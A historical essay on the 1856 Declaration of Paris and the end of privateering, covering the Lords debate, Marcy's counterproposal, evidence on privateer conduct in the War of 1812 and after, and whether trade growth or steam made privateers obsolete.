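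Both sides used the Prussian port of Memel as evidence. Russia had sent goods there overland, out of reach of the blockade. Derby argued this proved that blockade was no substitute for the old right of seizure, while Argyll argued it proved that the old right would not have helped. Which of them was right depends on who owned the goods when they left Memel, since Britain had only ever claimed the right to seize enemy property. Nobody told the House whether Russian exporters usually sold the goods to Prussian merchants at the frontier, in which case Argyll was right, or kept ownership until the goods reached London or Amsterdam, in which case the old rule would have let the navy seize them.

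The motion failed by 156 votes to 102, with peers present voting 88 to 56 and proxies 68 to 46. Lord Shaftesbury, to whom Clarendon had denounced privateering in 1854, voted with the government. Because it was a motion of censure, many peers probably voted to support or oppose the ministry itself, so the result is weak evidence of which of its arguments they believed.

### The Second Marcy Note

The signatories invited other maritime states to join, and in July 1856 Marcy replied for the United States in a letter to the French minister in Washington, which historians call the Second Marcy Note. On 12 August President Franklin Pierce sent the Senate the government's papers on the Declaration with his *Special Message*, and by the end of the month the London press was discussing Marcy's argument.

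William Marcy, the US Secretary of State, argued that the ban took nothing away from a state with a large peacetime navy, because its warships could still capture enemy merchant ships. The United States kept a small navy, just as it kept a small army, because Americans thought large permanent forces were expensive, dangerous to liberty and a temptation to go to war. In wartime it would rely on volunteers on land and on merchant ships fitted out as privateers at sea. Marcy's argument was that abolishing privateers while leaving navies free to capture merchant ships was like forbidding a country to raise volunteers while its neighbours kept their standing armies.

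Suppose one state has 100 warships and another has 20, and each has 1,000 merchant ships at sea. The stronger side can use 40 warships to contain the enemy's 20 and send the other 60 after merchant ships. The weaker side has no warships to spare, so it can attack the stronger side's trade only by licensing privateers. With 100 of them, it can do serious damage in return.

The comparison with volunteers has a weakness. A volunteer regiment took its orders and pay from the army, while a privateer's crew chose their own targets and lived on what they captured. The nearest equivalent on land would be an armed band that kept its plunder. But this objection concerns how privateers behaved. It does not answer Marcy's point about the balance of power, because a well-behaved privateer would have been just as useful to a state with few warships.

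Marcy then said the United States would accept the ban if the powers also exempted private property at sea, except contraband, from capture by warships. This offer became known as the Marcy amendment. *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation* describes it as a fifth article. It would have extended the ban from privateering to most raiding at sea.

Marcy's proposal to leave enemy merchant ships unharmed was awkward for Clarendon because it rested on his own premise. Two months earlier, Clarendon had told the Lords that he could see no reason why private property should be safe on land and not at sea. Later in that debate, Derby asked why, in that case, ministers did not let enemy merchant ships sail past British cruisers unharmed. "I defy you to draw the line," he said. Derby meant this as a warning, since he thought such a rule would end naval warfare.

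Britain had obvious reasons to refuse Marcy's amendment. Argyll's defence of the Declaration depended on the navy's continuing freedom to capture French merchant ships. Under the amendment, Britain would have lost that as well as the right to take French goods from neutral ships, leaving only blockade and contraband to use against an enemy's trade. Derby's speech would then have been very hard to answer. But the amendment also had something to offer Britain, which had the largest merchant fleet and so the most to protect. Palmerston seems to have been drawn to the idea. In a speech at Liverpool that autumn he favoured exempting private property, though he had second thoughts in the Commons in 1862. Piggott found it hard to believe that the man who wrote the firm despatch of April 1856 had made either speech.

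He also noted that Marcy never received a proper answer. According to Hansard, a minister confirmed to the Commons in July 1857 that the Americans had agreed to end privateering if private property at sea became immune. The minister added that the Foreign Office did not have the document in a form it could lay before Parliament.

In 1861 the United States offered to accede to the Declaration with some added words, but the French government refused. According to correspondence published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, France refused because the signatories had promised not to negotiate separately any arrangement that differed from the Declaration. This stretched the indivisibility pledge, because Marcy's plan kept all four rules and added to the first.

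Historians differ on whether the amendment was a serious proposal or a way to refuse the ban while looking more humane than the British. Lemnitzer, in the chapter *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'*, presents it as a counterproposal meant to thwart the ban. The naval historian Michael J. Crawford puts more weight on principle, arguing that the United States tied its policy on privateering to the immunity of private property at sea throughout the nineteenth century. Derby gave this view some support by mentioning a treaty between the United States and Prussia, negotiated by Benjamin Franklin, that already contained the idea. The proposal was probably both sincere and convenient. With its huge merchant fleet and small navy, the United States would have gained more from it than any other country, so Marcy's principle suited American interests at least as well as the ban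 suited British ones.

### Did Britain get anything?

Clarendon told the Lords that the end of privateering was "more than an equivalent" for the right Britain had given up. He went on to describe that right as a claim he knew "it would be impossible to sustain". If he believed that, Britain had traded away something it was going to lose anyway, so almost any return would have been more than an equivalent.

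Opponents doubted that Britain would gain anything in return. Carnarvon pointed out that the American president had already refused to give up privateering on any terms. *Mr Marcy on Privateering*, published in The Spectator on 23 August 1856, agreed that Britain could not compel the Americans to abandon it. The article argued that Britain had exchanged promises with states whose privateers it did not fear, and had weakened itself against the one state whose privateers it did fear. Piggott made the same argument sixty years later, when the United States had still not signed, complaining that Britain had given up two weapons for nothing.

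Britain did gain something from the ban, if only because France signed the declaration. In a war with France, which Derby himself treated as the great danger, French investors could no longer send out privateers against British trade. The gain to British shipowners was limited, since the French government could still put the same sailors into warships.

On the question of the United States, Harrowby and Argyll replied that a state that kept its privateers could not claim the Declaration's protection, so Britain would remain free to take enemy goods from American ships. Derby objected that in a war between Britain and the United States, France would be neutral and, as a party to the Declaration, would claim the right to carry American cargoes safely. American trade would then continue under the French flag while American privateers attacked British ships.

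Piggott's reading of the treaty closes this gap, at least on paper. He argued that a neutral that had joined the Declaration could not protect the goods of a belligerent that had not, because otherwise the clause limiting the Declaration to its parties would make no sense. If so, Britain could still seize American goods on French ships and license privateers against the United States, which means Piggott overstated his case. Derby's objection still holds in practice, though. A British captain who took American cotton from a French ship would have started the kind of quarrel the Declaration was supposed to prevent, and a British government already fighting the Americans might well have ordered him to leave the cotton alone.

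Lemnitzer answers Piggott differently. His article *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* argues that the Declaration ended privateering by closing most of the world's ports to privateers, so an American signature would hardly matter. With no neutral port open to it, a privateer off Ireland or in the Indian Ocean would have to sail its captures home across an ocean patrolled by the Royal Navy, and investors would put their money into something safer.

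This explains what Britain stood to gain better than anything ministers told the Lords. Its weak point is that the Declaration does not mention ports. Neutral governments would decide later whether to admit American privateers to their ports, so the Declaration gave Britain a good chance of weakening those privateers, but no guarantee.

None of the ministers who spoke on 22 May made the argument about ports. Argyll said only that the Declaration would have a powerful effect on public opinion and that he hoped the Americans would join. Clarendon called the Americans an important neutral that Britain should avoid offending, and described Marcy's note of 1854 as "very moderate" and "very dignified". He had privately advised Portugal that the Americans were natural buccaneers whom any enemy would be glad to see disarmed, but he could hardly have repeated that in public while Britain and the United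 States were close to war.

Clarendon was also less than frank about the law. In the debate he listed eminent writers who supported the new rule on neutral cargo, but on 11 April he had written privately that all the English lawyers opposed it. In 1854 government speakers had calmed critics by saying that Britain was waiving a right, not surrendering it. Now Clarendon asked whether Britain could possibly return to the right after waiving it once. Piggott had reason to be annoyed, since Clarendon had told Shaftesbury in 1854 that he hoped for a change he was not ready to announce.

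Clarendon's public reasons are therefore better evidence of what he thought the peers would accept than of why he signed. His claim that the ban repaid Britain for its concession is more credible than the rest. He had privately recommended the same exchange to Portugal, almost certainly before the Congress, so he did not invent it for the Lords. He did not say in public whose privateers he had in mind.

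## The record at sea: privateers' conduct and the disputes they caused

The best evidence on Clarendon's charge that privateers were little more than licensed pirates comes from the War of 1812, which Britain and the United States fought from June 1812 to early 1815. It was the last international war in which privateers played a major part, and courts, insurers and newspapers left enough records for historians to estimate the number of captures.

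### Counting the prizes

In *‘True, Publick and Notorious’*, Faye Kert (2021) identified at least 606 American privateers, compared with the usual figure of about 520. She included a ship if it had a commission number or appeared in more than one source. These ships held at least 1,172 letters of marque, because each cruise required a new one, as did any change of the ship's captain, name or rig.

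Prizes are harder to count. No government office directed the privateers, and the records of the federal courts that judged their captures are incomplete and scattered. Historians therefore rely heavily on *Niles' Weekly Register*, a Baltimore newspaper that listed 1,634 captures. Kert warns that the list includes duplicates and ships the British later recaptured, and omits other captures. Using *Niles'*, the London shipping paper *Lloyd's List* and other documents, she estimated that privateers took about 1,470 prizes. Her yearly figures for the US Navy add up to 172, but her table gives the total as 162.

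Other counts differ, but not greatly. *American Privateers in the War Of 1812* (2011), Timothy Good's catalogue of the captures in *Niles'*, credits privateers with more than 1,000. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of the catalogue attributes over 1,300 of more than 1,600 captures to them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Yes Privateers Mattered* (2014) gives a wider range and states that nobody knows the true number.

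| Source | Basis | Taken by privateers | Taken by the US Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kert | *Niles'*, *Lloyd's List* and other documents | about 1,470 | 172 |
| *American Privateers in the War Of 1812* | *Niles'* | more than 1,000 | fewer than 200 |
| U.S. Naval Institute | general estimate | 1,200 to 2,000 | about 250 |

In December 1814 the underwriters at Lloyd's told the House of Commons that the Americans had captured 1,175 British ships, of which 373 had since been recaptured or released. Lloyd's did not count uninsured ships, and the historian Brian Arthur, cited in the Naval Institute's article, estimates that its list left out nearly 500 ships. Adding these brings the total to nearly 1,700, close to Kert's combined figure of 1,642 for privateers and the navy. The agreement gives some support to both totals, but they are not fully independent because Kert also used *Lloyd's List*.

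According to Kert's figures, American privateers made between eight and nine captures for every one by the navy. By contrast, the records of the British prize court at Halifax, Nova Scotia, which she considers more reliable than the American ones, show 505 prizes brought in by the Royal Navy and 201 by colonial privateers. Britain had warships to spare for hunting merchant ships, while the United States started the war with about 15 warships in commission and later had trouble getting them past the British blockade. Marcy's 1856 argument about countries with small navies therefore had good historical grounds.

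Before a privateer could make money from a captured ship, a prize crew of four or five men had to sail her home through the blockade. By the end of 1813, captains were losing so many prizes on the way that they often burned them instead. Kert thinks about one prize in three reached port. *War of 1812, Part 28*, a post on the popular history blog Americana Corner, puts the figure for Baltimore's privateers at 138 out of 556, or about one in four. Only 27 per cent of the American privateers made more than one cruise.

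### Why a captain would seize a neutral ship

A privateer's crew worked for shares, so a cruise without prizes paid them nothing. Suppose a captain stops a Swedish ship whose cargo may secretly belong to an enemy merchant. The cargo would fetch $40,000, and he puts the chance that a court will condemn it at one in four. Sending the ship in for judgment will cost him $2,000 in lawyers' fees and lost time. On average he gains $8,000 by seizing the ship, even though he thinks the court will probably rule against him.

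A Swedish owner whose ship is seized by a privateer loses money even if the court returns everything to him. His cargo may have spoiled, he has missed his market, and he has had to hire a lawyer in a foreign port. If he complains to his king, the privateer captain's government has a dispute with Sweden over a ship it knew nothing about. The captain who decides to seize the ship bears none of these consequences.

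Bonds and prize courts were supposed to correct the problem, but they could do so only if captors regularly paid for bad captures. Lushington's recollections of the British courts suggest captors seldom did. Kert finds that the courts were usually quick and tended to favour the captor. Few owners appealed, and most of those who did were Spanish, Portuguese or Swedish subjects, who were supposed to be neutral in the war. She leaves open whether the owners who did not appeal were satisfied or unwilling to spend more time in court.

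Some seizures of doubtful cargoes were legitimate, because enemy merchants did hide their property under neutral names. The blockade made such seizures less attractive. A captain with few men to spare had little reason to put five of them aboard a Swedish ship that the Royal Navy would probably retake. He could burn an enemy merchantman to keep her out of British hands, but if he burned a neutral ship, he would have nothing to sell and would face a claim for damages.

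Naval officers, Clarendon's "men of honour", felt the same temptation. In April 1813 the Halifax privateer *Crown* captured a Boston brig within sight of a British warship, HMS *Atalante*. The warship's captain demanded a share of the prize. When the privateer's captain refused, the naval officer forced two of the privateer's crew into the navy, although the letter of marque was supposed to protect them from this. Two more deserted at the next port out of fear. But a naval captain had a salary, a career to protect and superiors who could recall him. Most privateers sailed on only one cruise, so a bad reputation would have done them little harm.

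It is unclear how much of the neutrals' losses came from privateers rather than warships. The Norfolk Towne Assembly, a local history group, says that by 1810 Britain had taken nearly 1,000 American ships, France 500, and smaller powers another 300. The United States was neutral in the wars between Britain and France, so these were heavy losses for a neutral, but the figures combine captures by privateers and warships. Warships seem to have made most of the British captures. According to the Halifax records, they brought in about five of every seven prizes there between 1812 and 1815, though most of those were enemy ships and the proportion may have been different for neutrals. If warships also did most of the damage to neutral trade, abolishing privateering would have removed only a small part of the grievance.

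### Fraud and kindness in the War of 1812

Some privateers cheated their own governments. Trading with the enemy was illegal, but selling a captured enemy cargo was legal, so a merchant who wanted to import British goods could arrange for a privateer to "capture" them. The *Lark*, a two-ton open boat from the coast of Maine, supposedly captured the 140-ton *Traveller*, which arrived in Portland with the *Lark* on its deck. The customs collector there suspected that the two crews had planned it, but could only recommend that the government revoke the *Lark*'s licence.

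Complaints of this kind were so common in New Brunswick that its lieutenant governor stopped issuing letters of marque early in 1813. In January 1814 James Monroe, then the American secretary of state, forbade customs collectors to license vessels with fewer than 20 men, which ruled out most of the small boats best suited to smuggling. Kert thinks this may have helped reduce smuggling by privateers. Governments could therefore deal with some kinds of indiscipline by changing who got a licence, without abolishing privateering.

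There is also evidence of good conduct. The American privateer *High Flyer* captured several coasting vessels in the West Indies and sent 72 prisoners in one of them to the British colony of Demerara, releasing them under a flag of truce. According to George Coggeshall's *History of the American privateers, and letters-of-marque, during our war with England*, the governor wrote to thank the privateer's captain for treating them kindly. Coggeshall had commanded American privateers and was hardly impartial, but a British governor had no obvious reason to flatter an enemy captain.

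Privateers could also cause a diplomatic dispute without doing anything wrong. In 1814 British warships attacked the American privateer *General Armstrong* in the harbour of Fayal in the Azores, which belonged to neutral Portugal. The resulting dispute took 40 years to settle. It would not have arisen if privateers had been banned, or if the British navy had respected neutral harbours.

### Baltimore goes to war with Spain

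Privateering caused much worse trouble after 1815, when American captains began sailing for Spain's rebelling colonies in the Americas. The colonies had no navies, and Baltimore had fast ships and experienced crews without enough work. In January 1817, while Congress was debating a new neutrality bill, Congressman John Randolph described the bill as a peace treaty between Spain and Baltimore.

*For Freedom and Profit* (Hopkins, 2008) describes how privateers obtained their commissions. Early in 1816 Thomas Taylor, who had already sailed as a privateer for Buenos Aires, arrived in Baltimore with six letters of marque against Spanish shipping. Agents of the rebel government in Buenos Aires later signed more than 100 blank commissions, and by 1819 one cost about $2,000. A government that sells blank commissions in a foreign country has little idea who will be fighting in its name. Captains could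 also choose whose commission to sail under. José Artigas, who led the revolt in what is now Uruguay, was fighting both Spain and Portugal, so his commission covered the ships of both.

Head, in *Independence on the Quarterdeck*, counts more than 40 privateers that sailed from Baltimore between 1816 and 1820. The publisher's description of Head's *Privateers of the Americas* puts the whole trade at more than 100 vessels, including those based in New Orleans, Galveston and Amelia Island in Spanish Florida. The newspaper *Niles'* claimed in 1820 that the trade employed 15,000 to 20,000 American seamen, at an average of 110 to a ship. That would require 136 to 182 ships, so the newspaper was probably exaggerating or counting some sailors more than once.

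John Danels was the most successful of the Baltimore captains. He reached Buenos Aires in 1818, sold his ship to the rebel government, became a citizen and bought the ship back. Neither he nor the ship was American on paper, which was supposed to exempt him from American neutrality law. He also held a commission from Artigas, although international law forbade a captain to sail for two governments at once. When officials in Buenos Aires became suspicious and asked him to take marines aboard, he agreed to wait for them until the next day but sailed that night. The officials declared him a pirate and seized the $10,000 bond that his backer had posted.

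Between July and September, Danels took about two dozen ships, nearly all of them Portuguese. Head puts the Portuguese losses at $1.5 million. Danels then went home to Baltimore, claimed that his ship, the *Irresistible*, was in danger of sinking and needed repairs, and deposited $488,000 in a local bank. On his next cruise he stopped British and American ships to search them for Spanish and Portuguese goods, which gave Britain and the United States reason to complain too.

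In the spring of 1819 sailors from another privateer, the *Creola*, stole the *Irresistible* from an anchorage off Venezuela with the help of some of her own crew. Hopkins says they wanted to go home to Baltimore. According to testimony Head cites, Danels had threatened them with jail or hanging unless they joined him. The sailors plundered ships of every nation on the way north and were tried for piracy. Two of the ringleaders, already under sentence of death, accused Danels of firing on a British merchantman after she had surrendered and killing her captain. Danels replied that a sailor had fired the gun against his orders, and the judge acquitted him.

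Another Baltimore captain, Joseph Almeida, recruited men for the *Louisa* in 1818 by telling them they would hunt seals in the Pacific Northwest. When some objected to becoming privateers instead, his officers called the loudest on deck one at a time, beat them and put them in chains. Almeida soon sailed away in a captured ship, and the crew mutinied against the officers he had left behind. Two 1820 pamphlets cited by Head describe an invasion of two of the Cape Verde islands and the murder of the captain and four crew of a British brig. *Plaintiffs v. Privateers* (2012), an article on the lawsuits of the period, mentions a prize crew who got drunk celebrating the Fourth of July and threw their captain overboard.

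Trials and pamphlets are full of the worst captains, while quiet cruises left fewer records. James Chaytor, one of the more careful captains, kept accounts that included the weekly menu and showed American customs officers his commission, orders and lists of guns. But he also told officials that the government of Buenos Aires owned his ship, when it belonged to him and two partners, and his friends wrote to him about which small ports would admit prize goods without questions. Head says the privateers commonly used this tactic of carefully obeying some rules in order to break others.

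The privateers were hard for their own governments to control, but they could be careful about whom they attacked. Many sold their prizes and cargoes in the Dutch, Danish and Swedish islands of the Caribbean, and they generally left those countries' ships alone. When Spain and Portugal complained, the island governors said that their home countries lacked the naval strength to help. Britain officially supported Spain and Portugal, but merchants in Jamaica grew rich on the captured goods and had influence in London.

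### The laws of 1817 and 1818

In 1793, after President Washington declared the United States neutral in the war between Britain and France, the French envoy Edmond-Charles Genet recruited American ships and sailors as privateers and told French consuls to set up prize courts in American ports. It was unclear whether the government could prosecute the Americans who joined him. Congress settled this in June 1794 by making it a crime for an American citizen to accept, within the country, a commission to serve "a foreign prince or state" in war.

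Defence lawyers in Baltimore argued that the rebel governments were neither princes nor states because the United States had not recognised them. Luis de Onís, the Spanish minister, and José Correia da Serra, the Portuguese minister, repeatedly protested about the ships leaving American ports. Monroe later credited Correia da Serra with inspiring the changes to the law. Spain also linked the privateers to its negotiations with the United States over Florida, so the dispute could affect those talks as well as the American government's reputation.

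The U.S. Congress's *Neutrality act of March 3, 1817* closed the loophole by extending the ban on arming ships to those meant to serve "any colony, district, or people". In April 1818 Congress replaced all the earlier neutrality acts with a single law, which required customs collectors to detain a ship built for war if the circumstances made it likely that she would attack a friendly country. But legislators who favoured the rebels weakened the bill by leaving out most acts that Americans committed outside the United States.

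Hopkins blames the weak enforcement mainly on juries that sympathised with the rebels and would not convict. Some officials also made little effort. After the 1817 act passed, the customs collector in Providence asked his colleague in Boston whether he was taking the bonds it required, and he said no. John Quincy Adams, Monroe's secretary of state, suspected officials in Baltimore of corruption. Hopkins names the city's customs collector and its federal judge, Theodorick Bland, as possible silent partners in the privateers. But Bland ruled for the Spanish and Portuguese owners in several valuable cases, which counts somewhat against the suspicion about him.

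Civil suits worked better than prosecutions. Bland acquitted Danels of violating the neutrality acts, but the Portuguese consul sued him for the $300,000 in coin he had taken from the *Gran Pará* and won in every court up to the Supreme Court. *Plaintiffs v. Privateers* cites nine Supreme Court decisions on captures of this kind between 1819 and 1825. A foreign owner could recover his property if it reached the United States and he could afford the lawyers, but this did little for owners whose ships had been sunk.

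By late 1819 most of the rebel governments had stopped issuing commissions, partly under pressure from the United States and the European powers. Even so, the public in Baltimore had supported the privateers. This made it more convincing when John Mason warned in 1854 that the neutrality law depended on public support.

### Quarrels that governments had not chosen

The political scientist Janice Thomson built a general theory from episodes like these in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994). For centuries, she argued, European rulers let private people use force abroad, as privateers, as mercenaries and through trading companies with their own armies. This was cheap, and rulers often took a share of the profits. If a venture went badly, they could claim it was a private matter. But private fighters had their own aims. They attacked the wrong people, kept fighting after peace was made,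 and drew their home governments into quarrels those governments had not chosen. To avoid this, states gradually took responsibility for violence that started on their territory, and expected other states to do the same.

The American neutrality laws fit this theory well. A few hundred investors and captains in one city came close to choosing the country's foreign policy, and Congress tried to take that choice back. The theory fits the Declaration of Paris less well, because Congress did not give up its own right to license privateers. Peace societies sent it four petitions in 1819 and 1820 asking it to do so. One of them, Crawford records, warned that men who had plundered under the law might continue "in defiance" of it. The crew of the *Irresistible* had just done much the same. Congress kept privateering anyway, and in 1856 the United States, which had the most recent experience of privateers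 out of control, refused to abolish them.

This was consistent. The Baltimore captains had embarrassed the United States by sailing under foreign commissions, and a neutrality law dealt with that. Giving up American commissions would not have addressed the problem, and would have deprived the country of its main way of attacking enemy trade.

Complaints about privateers also cannot by themselves explain why seven powers acted in the spring of 1856. Privateering was already at least five centuries old, and the complaints were almost as old. Around 1600, the Italian jurist Alberico Gentili was representing Spanish merchants in disputes over captures in the English admiralty courts. A ban was not a new idea either. In a 1785 treaty, the United States and Prussia promised not to license privateers against each other's trade, but no other country accepted the same terms.

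By 1856 the abuses had largely stopped. The United States last commissioned privateers in the War of 1812, the rebel privateers had mostly disappeared by 1821, and the last burst of South American privateering came in the war between Argentina and Brazil later in the 1820s. The trouble privateers caused gave governments far more reason to ban them in 1820 than in 1856.

A supporter of Thomson's theory could reply that the long peace made an old grievance easy to settle. During the War of 1812, a ban would have hurt the owners of several hundred ships, the crews who hoped for prize money and the government that collected duty on captured cargoes. By 1856 almost nobody in Europe made a living from privateering, so ministers could remove a well-known source of disputes without upsetting anyone at home. This reply is plausible and helps explain why most signatories agreed so readily. It also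 fits the refusal of the United States, which stood to lose from the ban.

But states would have lost almost as little by giving up privateering in 1836 or 1846. Having little to lose explains why nobody resisted the ban, but not why anyone proposed it. In 1854 Britain and France feared that Russia would send commissions to American captains, as Buenos Aires had done. Clarendon's advice to Portugal also concerned the damage American privateers could do, which is not the motive Thomson's theory would suggest.

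## Ships, trade and navies: whether steam had made privateers obsolete

Governments might have banned privateers in 1856 because steam had made them useless. A steam warship could travel in a calm or straight into the wind, so it could catch a raider that relied on sails. To keep up, a private owner would have needed an engine and coal, which cost much more than the few extra guns and men that had once turned a merchant ship into a privateer. Governments with permanent navies also no longer needed private help.

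People made versions of this argument long before and long after 1856. In a 1782 essay that Crawford summarises, Benjamin Franklin calculated that privateering stopped paying as soon as the enemy armed its merchant ships and sailed them in convoy. Thirty years later American privateers took well over a thousand British ships. In 1907 Joseph Choate, an American delegate to a peace conference at The Hague, said that warships had become so specialised that converting merchant ships was impractical. Crawford notes that supporters of the Declaration had used the same argument. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a privateer only had to escape warships and overpower merchant ships, most of which carried few guns or none.

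Calling privateers obsolete could mean that they no longer worked for anyone, that they still worked but were of little use to a state with a strong navy, or that navies wanted to get rid of them because they competed for sailors and prizes. Each claim needs different evidence, and each fits some countries and decades better than others.

### Slow ships and fast raiders

*Progress of British Shipping*, a set of tables that runs to 1885, gives the tonnage of British ships in home and foreign trade, excluding river steamers.

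| Year | Sailing ships (tons) | Steamers (tons) | Steam's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1851 | 3,216,194 | 144,741 | 4% |
| 1861 | 3,918,511 | 441,184 | 10% |
| 1872 | 4,245,904 | 1,515,704 | 26% |
| 1880 | 3,750,442 | 2,594,135 | 41% |
| 1883 | 3,369,959 | 3,656,103 | 52% |

In 1856, then, steam's share was probably about 7 per cent. Steamers carried more of the cargo than these percentages suggest, because a steamer could make more voyages in a year than a sailing ship of the same size. But even if each ton of steamer carried as much in a year as three tons of sailing ship, steamers would have carried only about an eighth of the cargo in 1851 and a quarter in 1861.

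The stock of slow merchant ships that privateers could have targeted kept growing after the ban. British sailing tonnage was a third larger in 1872 than in 1851. Sailing ships lasted longest on the longest routes. Steamers took over the bulk passenger trade to Australia only in the early 1880s, almost two decades after they had done so on the North Atlantic.

Britain also had more trade to lose than before. British shipping entering and leaving the country's ports rose from 6.5 million tons in 1840 to 10.7 million in 1854. Foreign shipping grew faster, from 31 to 42 per cent of the total, helped by the repeal of the Navigation Laws, which had protected British shipping until 1850. In a war, most of those foreign ships would be neutral, and the Declaration would protect British goods aboard them from the enemy. That rule, which Derby treated as a plain loss, therefore also had some value for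 Britain.

Steam warships were a real danger to a privateer under sail, particularly in a calm, and navies were changing to steam quickly, as Lemnitzer notes in *Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us*. But a warship had to find the privateer first, and in a strong wind a fast sailing ship could still outrun many steamers. Every warship searching for a privateer was also unavailable for other duties. The American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan later defended commerce raiding on the grounds that it tied up more of the enemy's ships than it used.

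Privateers could use steam engines too, and Clarendon told the Lords that he feared this. Their main difficulty would have been fuel. According to GG Archives' *Coal Used in Steamships*, an account from 1887, ocean-going ships were slow to adopt the improved boilers already common on American rivers, and coal consumption fell only gradually. A steam privateer of 1856 could save coal by cruising under sail and lighting its boilers for a chase, but it would eventually need more, and far from home it could buy coal only in a neutral port. Sailing privateers used neutral ports mainly to sell prizes and take on food and water. Because steam privateers would also have depended on them for fuel, closing those ports to privateers was more effective against steamers.

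The cost of engines is a less serious objection. The number of British merchant steamers rose from 520 in 1851 to 997 in 1861, so private investors could afford them. A shipowner who had already recovered the cost of a steamer through peacetime trade would have had to pay only for guns, coal and a larger crew.

Investors had always shared the cost of privateering. In 1779 ten people split the £2,034 cost of fitting out the *Enterprise* of Liverpool, and the largest share was three-sixteenths. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh (2015), in *Privateers! Their History and Future*, put the cost of a typical American privateer in the War of 1812 at about $25,000, not counting any advances on the crew's wages. They argue that improvements in technology later made it hard to convert private ships to military use, but their example, an attack submarine, has little bearing on 1856.

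The United States had plenty of ships that could have served as privateers. If only 2 percent of its 5.3 million tons of merchant shipping was fast enough for raiding, that would still be 106,000 tons, equal to more than 200 ships of 500 tons each. American shipyards, which built almost entirely in wood, could quickly add more. They launched about 157,000 tons in the poor year of 1859 and about 416,000 in 1864. Most of these ships were sailing vessels, and the Royal Navy would no doubt have caught many of them. It had also caught many American privateers in the War of 1812, but the rest did enough damage to alarm Lloyd's.

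Privateering was still viable in 1856, at least for a war between Britain and the United States. But British privateering had already collapsed before any navy had a steam fleet.

### Why British merchants gave up raiding

The best figures on this collapse come from Hillmann and Gathmann (2010), in *Overseas Trade and the Decline of Privateering*. They took every tenth commission in the British Admiralty court's surviving registers from 1689 to 1815, which gave them 2,483 cruises. They matched these with court records of prizes and added figures for trade and the size of the main European navies. They also used earlier historians' work to estimate the total number of privateering ships in each war.

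| War years | British privateering ships | As a share of British merchant ships |
|---|---|---|
| 1689–1697 | 406 | 18% |
| 1702–1713 | 1,343 | 41% |
| 1739–1748 | 1,191 | 17% |
| 1756–1763 | 1,679 | 23% |
| 1775–1783 | 2,676 | 36% |
| 1793–1802 | 1,795 | 18% |
| 1803–1815 | 1,810 | 9% |

Privateering peaked during the American Revolution and fell steeply in the wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France. Hillmann and Gathmann explain that as British trade grew, merchants gave up more profit by sending their ships raiding instead of trading. Over the same years French trade shrank, so there was less to capture. French exports in 1797 were 36 per cent of their level before the French Revolution, largely because France had lost its colonial trade.

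One test of this is a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several causes. It relates the number of privateers in the sample each year to the value of British and French trade, the size of the Royal Navy and rival navies, and how much of the year Britain was at war. More French trade went with more privateers, and more British trade with fewer. Four extra Royal Navy ships went with about one fewer privateer in the sample, equivalent to about ten in reality.

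From these results they conclude that changes in trade account for 54 per cent of the decline after 1783 and the growth of the navy for only 16 per cent. These percentages appear to be mistaken. Multiplying their estimates by the changes in trade gives a predicted fall of about 54 ships, which the draft reports as 54 per cent, although the actual fall was from 80 ships to 40. The comparison between the two causes is more reliable, and by their method trade mattered more than three times as much as the navy. In the published article of the same title, however, Hillmann and Gathmann (2011) write that the decline had as much to do with an expanding maritime economy as with Britain's rising naval power.

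The effects of trade and the navy are also hard to separate. After 1784, having ten more warships was associated with a 6.3 per cent lower risk that an enemy would take or sink a British slave ship, while before 1749 the size of the navy had made no difference. Safer voyages were more profitable, which gave merchants another reason to trade instead of raid. Some of the effect credited to trade was therefore probably due to the navy that protected it.

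They also find that the rewards of raiding fell sharply. The number of prizes per 100 commissions fell from 73 in the war of 1702–1713 to about ten in the Napoleonic War. The expected revenue from a commission, at 1700 prices, fell from £4,924 in the Seven Years' War to £237 in the Napoleonic War.

These figures probably exaggerate how much harder raiding had become, because the kind of ship that took a commission had changed. Some privateers were private men-of-war, which only hunted for prizes. Others were armed merchant ships that carried cargo and took a commission in case they met something worth capturing. Private men-of-war fell from an estimated 30 per cent of privateers in the American Revolution to under 10 per cent in the Napoleonic War. A commission also exempted a merchant ship from the wartime rule that merchant ships sail together under naval escort, which gave owners who wanted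 to avoid convoys another reason to take one. If such a ship came home with sugar and no prizes, the figures count her as an unsuccessful raider, even though her owner may have been satisfied with the voyage.

Even with these reservations, the study is strong evidence that British privateering declined for reasons unrelated to steam. It also helps to explain why Britain gave up so little by accepting the ban. The merchants who would have had to fund new privateers had mostly stopped funding them by 1815, and British trade had grown a great deal since then.

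The same reasoning suggests the opposite for the United States. In a war with Britain, the Royal Navy would have blockaded American ports, as it did in the War of 1812. American shipowners could no longer have earned much from trade, so they would have given up little by turning to raiding, and Britain's merchant fleet, the largest in the world, would have offered them targets. Hillmann and Gathmann's data stop in 1815 and cover only ships from the British Isles, so applying their findings to America in 1856 is a guess, though a reasonable one, since American owners had behaved this way in 1812. Rich American cargoes might also have tempted some British owners back into privateering.

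### Who could do without privateers

Economists have often treated privateering as a question of how a state should buy naval force. Anderson and Gifford take this approach in *Privateering and the Private Production of Naval Power* (1991), and Alexander Tabarrok's 2007 article *The Rise, Fall, and Rise Again of Privateers* describes privateering as a case of "contracting out". A government has to pay for its navy in both peace and war, while privateers are paid for by investors, and only once there is a war.

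Privateers could also be ready quickly, as Tabarrok shows with the *Comet* of Baltimore. Her owners had seen war coming, and she received her commission on 29 June 1812, eleven days after Congress declared it. She left harbour on 12 July and took her first prize two weeks later. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh estimate that the owners received about $220,000 from her captures and cargoes during the war. But the *Comet* was unusually successful, and many other investors lost their money.

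Privateers could do only part of a navy's work. Nicholas Ross, who studied the choice facing the early American government, notes that they could only raid merchant ships but required no extra taxes or public debt. The United States relied mainly on its navy against the Barbary states of North Africa and in an undeclared war with France, and more on privateers in the War of 1812. Hillmann and Gathmann add that privateers preferred to hunt alone and were hard to supervise, so they were of little use for blockades or convoys.

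How much a country lost by giving up privateers therefore depended on how it planned to fight. Britain meant to shut the enemy's ports and protect its own convoys, and privateers were poor at both. The United States had too few warships for either task and needed a way to hurt a stronger enemy's trade. Crawford writes that in December 1854 President Pierce turned down a Prussian suggestion that all countries renounce privateers, using the argument about small navies that Marcy developed in 1856.

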